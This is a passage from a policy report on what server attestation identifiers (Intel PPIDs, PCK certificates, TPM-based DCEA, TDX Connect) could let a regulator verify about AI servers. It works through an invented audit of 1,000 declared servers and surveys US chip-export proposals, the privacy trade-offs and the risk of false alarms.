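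It is not entirely clear which machines produced these figures. Rezabek and colleagues describe the TPM tests as using Google Cloud, but also write that, judging by the machines' public IP address, OVH hosted them in Canada. The 1.1-second figure comes from a local bare-metal server.

The evaluation covers only speed. Rezabek and colleagues did not measure how much time the protocol adds when a server starts, and they report no attempt to attack the prototype. The totals are sums of separate measurements, not timings of a complete check. To estimate the time needed to match the TPM's event log with TDX, they timed a reconstruction of the log, which they consider similar work. They did not test whether response times can expose a distant machine, which would be difficult if normal delays vary by more than the extra travel time.

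### What the second chip reveals

DCEA gives the verifier more identifiers than an ordinary quote does. The certificate for a virtual TPM often contains the cloud region and zone, which the customer may want to keep private. Rezabek and colleagues suggest comparing the quotes inside the trust domain and releasing only a yes or no. The verifier would then have to use the TDX quote to check that the trust domain runs the right comparison software, and that quote would still contain the PPID.

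Rezabek and colleagues also suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The customer could use one to prove that the server belongs to a company on an approved list without naming the company. They expect the main difficulty to be persuading cloud companies to publish the certificates or PPIDs that the proof would require.

If an operator clones a virtual machine together with its TPM attestation key, a verifier may be unable to tell the copies apart. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public registry of attestation keys so that verifiers can detect duplicate keys.

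### Human vetting compared with a certified chip

The list depends on people who vetted a server in the past, and DCEA depends on a cloud company that certified its TPM:

| | Proof of Cloud list | DCEA |
|---|---|---|
| Which identifier is used | PPID, or AMD's chip ID | The TPM's endorsement key and attestation key |
| Who vouches for the server | Members of the alliance | The cloud company |
| Who can read the identifier | Anyone who receives the quote | Anyone who receives the TPM evidence, unless the trust domain withholds it |
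| How long the approval lasts | Until the alliance revokes it or the PPID changes | Until the certificate expires or the company revokes it |
| What a successful check proves | The alliance approved a server with this PPID | A TPM certified by the company vouches for the measured software |
| Does it check the host software? | No | Yes, most strongly on bare-metal servers |

The list is easier to adopt than DCEA because it works with ordinary quotes, whereas DCEA requires a hosting company to issue certificates and give customers access to a TPM. Flashbots notes that cloud companies may be reluctant to expose internal details of their platforms.

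Neither a TPM nor a processor can detect its location, so a stolen server could keep both its listed PPID and its certified TPM. The alliance would have to learn of the theft and revoke the entry, and the cloud company would have to revoke the certificate.

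## What a regulator could learn about an individual server from these systems

A regulator that receives a valid quote can confirm that a server is genuine and recognise it later. To learn who owns the server or where it is, the regulator needs a statement from a person or company.

### The cases compared

This table answers the five questions for each case:

| Case | Which identifier | Who assigns it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it proves |
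|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-socket Xeon E server | PPID | The processor, from Intel's factory key | Intel, the operator and anyone with a quote | As long as the processor | This is the same processor |
| Two-socket server | PPID and PIID | The server, when it creates its platform keys | Intel, the operator and anyone with a quote | Until new platform keys replace the old ones | This is the same platform instance |
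| One TDX quote | QE-ID and attestation key | The quoting enclave | Anyone with the quote | Until a new owner epoch, or for the key some security updates | Two quotes came from the same server |
| Security update | PCK certificate | Intel | Anyone with a quote | One patch level | The platform has at least these updates |
| Google's registry | Host record for a PPID | Google | Anyone with the PPID | Google does not say | Google lists this host in a region |
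| Ownership endorsement | PIID with an owner's name | The owner, or a company acting for it | Anyone who receives the file | Five years by default | The issuer names this owner |
| Proof of Cloud list | PPID or AMD chip ID | The chip or server; the alliance approves it | Anyone with a quote | Until revocation or a new PPID | The alliance approved this machine |
| DCEA | The TPM's keys | The TPM; the cloud company certifies it | Anyone who receives the TPM evidence | Until the certificate expires or the company revokes it | A certified TPM vouches for the measured software |

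The last column assumes that nobody has copied the server's keys, which a regulator cannot take for granted if it is checking the operator itself.

### Five claims a regulator might want to check

The PCK certificate and a signature made with the PCK support the claim that a server is a genuine Intel platform, but the regulator has to trust Intel's certification. The operator cannot produce either without a genuine platform or a stolen key.

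A regulator can check whether two quotes come from the same platform by comparing their PPIDs. This relies on Intel, which signed both certificates. Two different PPIDs do not prove that there are two servers, because one server's PPID may have changed after a factory reset.

Intel's certificate does not name the server's owner, so a regulator who wants to confirm that a server belongs to a particular company needs an ownership endorsement or an entry in a registry such as Google's. Either is only as reliable as its issuer, which is often the company under investigation. A signed endorsement can still help the regulator, because a false one is evidence against the company that signed it.

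To learn a server's location, a regulator would have to trust the cloud company when using Google's registry or the certificates in DCEA, and the list's members when using the Proof of Cloud list.

Response times could provide independent evidence of a server's location. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from less than 200 kilometres away. Creating a quote is too slow for this test. Rezabek and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds for a TDX quote on a managed virtual machine, long enough for a signal to travel 5,000 kilometres and back. The regulator could instead check one quote that contains the hash of an enclave's key, then time short messages signed with that key.

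Even location checks on AI chips would not identify a building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The PCK certificate describes the host platform, not the GPUs or other accelerators attached to it. To confirm that a server hosts particular AI chips, a regulator needs separate evidence from the accelerators, vouched for by their manufacturer.

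### What TDX Connect adds

TDX Connect extends TDX by giving a trust domain an encrypted connection to a device such as a GPU. The device must support certain security protocols for PCI Express, the standard connection between a server's processors and its accelerators. In *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, Intel employee AnandP wrote that Intel supports TDX Connect on many Xeon 6 processors and that Nvidia planned to support the same approach on its Blackwell GPUs. AnandP did not expect operating systems and devices to be ready for TDX Connect until later in 2025.

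The PCI Express protocols work roughly like this:

1. The GPU presents a certificate from its manufacturer and signed measurements of its firmware.
2. The host processor and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the link between them.
3. The GPU locks its configuration, so the hypervisor cannot change it unnoticed.
4. Software in the trust domain checks the evidence. If it accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the trust domain's protected memory directly.

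A TDX quote has no field for attached devices, but a program in the trust domain could collect the GPUs' certificates and put a hash of them, together with the regulator's nonce, in the quote's report data. If the regulator recognises the program from its measurements, it has evidence that a trust domain on the platform with this PPID was using these particular GPUs. The regulator is then trusting Intel about the platform, the GPU manufacturer about the GPUs, and whoever reviewed the program.

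GPUs can also work with trust domains without TDX Connect. In a white paper on AI security, Intel describes an interim method for Nvidia accelerators that uses "bounce buffers", areas of memory through which software passes the data. This method is slower, and it may provide weaker evidence of which machine contains the GPU, because the operator's software carries the messages and could forward them to a GPU elsewhere. With TDX Connect, the host processor has the keys for the encrypted link, which should make such forwarding much harder.

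The evidence from TDX Connect covers only the GPUs that the operator has assigned to the trust domain. If a server has eight GPUs and the operator assigns four, the other four do not appear. A regulator can therefore use this evidence to confirm declared chips, but not to show that a server has no others.

### An invented example: 1,000 declared servers

Suppose an operator declares 1,000 servers with two processors each and gives the regulator each server's PIID. Every quarter, the regulator sends a different nonce for each server. A small SGX enclave on the host answers with a quote, so customers' trust domains do not have to take part.

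In the first quarter the regulator receives 1,000 valid quotes with 1,000 different PPIDs, and every PIID is on the declared list. A server's PPID and PIID come from the same certificate and change together, so the PIIDs are not independent proof.

The quotes show that 1,000 sets of platform keys are in use, but there could be fewer than 1,000 servers. An owner who has backed up a server's key blobs could, in principle, switch it between two registered identities. Given enough time, 500 servers could each answer under one identity, restart, and answer again under the other. A server can use only one set of platform keys at a time, so the regulator could prevent this by requiring all the answers in less time than a restart takes.

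The quotes also do not confirm that there are 2,000 processors, because a PCK certificate does not give the number of packages.

#### The second quarter

Several things happen before the next check:

| Event | Servers | Known PPIDs that answer | New PPIDs that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only security updates | 940 | 940 | 0 |
| The operator replaces one processor with Intel's approval | 20 | 20 | 0 |
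| The operator does a factory reset and registers the server again | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The operator sells the server, which stops answering | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The operator adds a server without declaring it | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,005 | 960 | 30 |

The regulator sees 960 known PPIDs and 30 new ones, and finds 40 of the original PPIDs missing. It does not see the causes listed in the first column.

**Resets.** The operator says that the 30 new PPIDs belong to servers it has reset. They could equally belong to 30 newly bought servers that replaced 30 it had smuggled abroad. The processors' registration IDs (PRIDs) would settle this, because the 30 old and 30 new manifests should list the same 60 processors if the servers were only reset. The regulator would need a reliable way to check those manifests, such as Intel's proposed Platform Composition Manifest, a signed record of which processors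 belong to a PIID.

The 20 repaired servers look unchanged, even though 20 of their processors were replaced. If the removed processors still work, someone could use them to build ten more two-socket servers without changing the regulator's count.

If the buyer of a resold server keeps its platform keys and also has to report to the regulator, the same PPID will appear in the buyer's fleet and the regulator can trace the sale. If the buyer resets the server, the old PPID disappears. A buyer who cooperates with the seller could also keep the server responding from its new location. The regulator would then see 970 known PPIDs and have no sign that ten servers had moved.

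**Undeclared servers.** The five extra servers never receive a nonce, so the count gives only the minimum number of servers the operator has. The regulator could look for undeclared servers by secretly renting virtual machines and comparing their PPIDs with the declared list. If the operator rented out all 995 servers it now has, the regulator would need machines on about 450 randomly chosen hosts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. If 50 servers were undeclared, about 60 hosts would be enough. This method cannot find servers that the operator keeps for its own use.

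The operator could also have copied its servers' keys, in which case the 1,000 answers might come from one computer.

#### Why a fixed schedule is weak

If a quarterly check falls on a known date, the operator could lend out servers for most of the quarter and have them back in time to answer. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes a similar objection to a US bill on tracking exported AI chips. The bill lists "periodic" audits as one option, but Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because companies could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

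A regulator can request quotes at random more easily than it can arrange random visits. Checking all 1,000 servers once a week would require 52,000 quotes a year, and each takes a server about a second or less to produce, according to timings from Rezabek and colleagues. Random checks would make it harder to lend servers out, but they would not reveal that a server is far away if it can still respond.

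### Servers that cannot or do not answer

The operator has to enable SGX, register the server where necessary and run software that answers attestation requests. The operator can also turn SGX off in the BIOS. A regulator therefore can't conclude anything from a server's failure to answer, unless the law or a licence requires an answer.

Even with such a duty, a server's failure to respond would often have an innocent cause. If 1% of the servers were down for repairs at any time, about ten of the 1,000 would fail to respond to each check. The regulator would need a procedure for these cases, such as a second request or a visit.

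Intel's certificate chain does not cover servers with AMD or Arm host processors. This is a serious gap for AI, because even Nvidia's own systems use different host processors. Its DGX B200 server has two Intel Xeon processors, but its GB200 systems pair the same generation of GPU with Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processors, so an Intel-based registry could include the DGX B200 but not the GB200 systems. AMD has its own chip identifiers, so a regulator could run a parallel scheme for AMD servers, but it would have to work out again what each identifier proves.

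### Three ways to get the data

#### Quotes from operators

Of the three sources, only quotes can show that a platform's key is in use now. The regulator can check quotes without telling Intel which servers it is examining, but it depends on the operator to declare every server and respond to requests for quotes.

#### Owners' records

Ownership endorsements and registries provide names and regions that quotes lack. A regulator could require every operator to issue endorsements, which would give it signed declarations in one format.

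A regulator could also sign endorsements itself. An inspector could visit a data centre, read the PIIDs, endorse the servers found there and record the address separately. This record would be independent of the operator at the time of the visit, but would become unreliable as the operator moved or reset servers.

#### Intel's registration records

Intel's records could reveal platforms that an operator has not declared. If Intel has kept the PRIDs, the records might also let it link a server's identities before and after a reset. They would give a regulator identifiers and processor types, but not a list of owners and addresses. A regulator also could not use them to confirm that a registered server is still running.

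A regulator could try to link the records to companies through Intel's subscriptions for retrieving PCK certificates. Intel (2023) requires anyone who accepts its terms of use for a company to have authority to bind that company. A subscription may therefore identify a company, though not necessarily the server's owner.

A regulator might also learn something from network addresses. Intel's general privacy notice, last reviewed in March 2026, lists IP addresses among the connection information that devices may send. The notice covers Intel's products broadly, so it does not establish that Intel stores an address with each platform's registration.

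Companies other than Intel may also hold some records, because under Intel's terms, affiliates and third parties may provide its SGX and TDX services. The contract for Intel Trust Authority, the separate service that checks quotes, defines usage data broadly, to include which resources a customer accesses and how the customer uses them, but not the customer's content. An order for that service's records might therefore reveal more about a server's use than its registration would.

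A contract between Intel and its customers cannot override a valid legal order. What a regulator could obtain would depend on its powers, whether they extend to Intel or the company holding the records, and what that company has kept.

### What current laws and proposals require

US lawmakers want to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China, so their proposals concern exported accelerators, not servers in general. The most relevant proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office.

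Congress had not enacted the bill by 4 December 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

An earlier version shows what the law might require. In June 2026, Huizenga offered it as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), part of the House's work on the defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose from these methods:

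- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a US company, or another entity the department considers reliable, that all the products are accounted for
- location checks that measure signals between the product and a trusted landmark server
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the product to a forbidden country

"Attestation" in this list means a formal statement by a company, not a signed quote from a processor. The department could also keep a record of each product's location and current user, which would be a government registry of individual AI chips or the servers that contain them. It could require companies involved in making, selling or distributing the products to supply the information.

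Huizenga's text does not mention host processor attestation, and it excludes central processing units from the covered chips, but its covered products include some computers as well as chips. The department could therefore arguably accept evidence from the host processor under the fourth method, or let an enclave run the software for a location check. Neither would require hardware changes, which the text does not direct the department to mandate. The requirements would not apply to products inside the United States, so the law could not support a registry of American data centres.

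The industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

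Nvidia has since adopted its own tracking requirement. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the location and identity of Nvidia's products and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the servers, along with network delays. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

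Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A PPID would not help a regulator much with this rule, because it identifies the host and not the customer using the chips.

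The Senate passed another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, on 20 May 2026. It would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling, according to California Insider's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. Whistleblowers could reveal undeclared servers that an operator keeps for its own use. A regulator could not find these servers by renting virtual machines and comparing PPIDs.

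None of these measures depends on host processor attestation. GPU-based checks suit their purpose better, because a smuggler can move a GPU to a server with a different host processor.

### Should a regulator use the identifiers as a registry?

The main argument for a server registry based on fresh quotes is that the identifiers already exist. Intel issues the certificates, many servers can produce quotes without new hardware, and the verification software is free. If a regulator relies on an operator's spreadsheet instead, anyone who edits it can deceive the regulator. To add a fake server to the quote-based registry, the operator would need another genuine platform, a copied key or a second identity on an existing server.

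A registry would also make inspections more efficient. An inspector could choose 30 servers at random, request quotes from them on site and compare the PPIDs with the operator's declaration. The visit would provide evidence of where the servers are, and the PPIDs would let the regulator recognise them in later remote checks.

#### Privacy

A permanent identifier lets different recipients combine what they know about a server. If the regulator collected quotes from customers' trust domains, it could also see measurements of their software and which customers used the same host.

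Knauth and colleagues considered anonymity unnecessary in data centres. A separate enclave on the host can answer the regulator without revealing anything about customers' software. The regulator could store each PPID as a keyed hash, which nobody can match to a quote without the secret key. These measures would help large cloud companies and their customers, but a small organisation with one server would still have a permanent entry in the regulator's records that identifies it.

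#### Commercial secrets and security

A complete registry would reveal how many servers a company has, how fast it is growing and which processors it buys. If the registry also recorded patch levels, a leaked copy would show attackers which servers lacked security fixes. The regulator would have to check patch levels, because a key on an outdated platform is easier to steal, but it could delete them after each check.

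Nvidia has raised a broader security objection to government controls in chips, arguing in 2025 that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). This objection does not apply directly to quotes, which let a regulator identify a server but not control it. Huizenga's text also does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

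A government could still come to use a registry to control servers. Software owners can already refuse to send secrets to a server that fails attestation. If a government required them to refuse any server missing from its registry, removing a server's entry would stop it from running their software, even though the hardware still worked. A law could limit the registry to inspections and export enforcement, but a later government could change that law.

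#### Cost and lost sales

Operators would have to answer checks, report repairs and explain missing servers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that new US export rules were already time-consuming for honest customers. But he also said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. Huizenga's text would similarly let the department recommend looser export controls for products with security mechanisms.

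An Intel-only registry might also push buyers towards AMD or Arm host processors, either to evade registration or, for honest operators, to avoid the paperwork. Applying the rule to every server with covered AI chips, whatever its host processor, would remove that incentive.

#### False alarms

Ordinary maintenance can make a server look as if it has been smuggled. Replacing the motherboard in a Xeon Scalable server, for example, can change its PPID. If the regulator treated every missing PPID as a diverted server, it would wrongly accuse some operators of moving their machines. Huizenga's text would give companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they had to report a failed check. A registry of host platforms would need the same allowance, and operators would have to keep their old manifests to show that a repaired server still had the processors they had declared.
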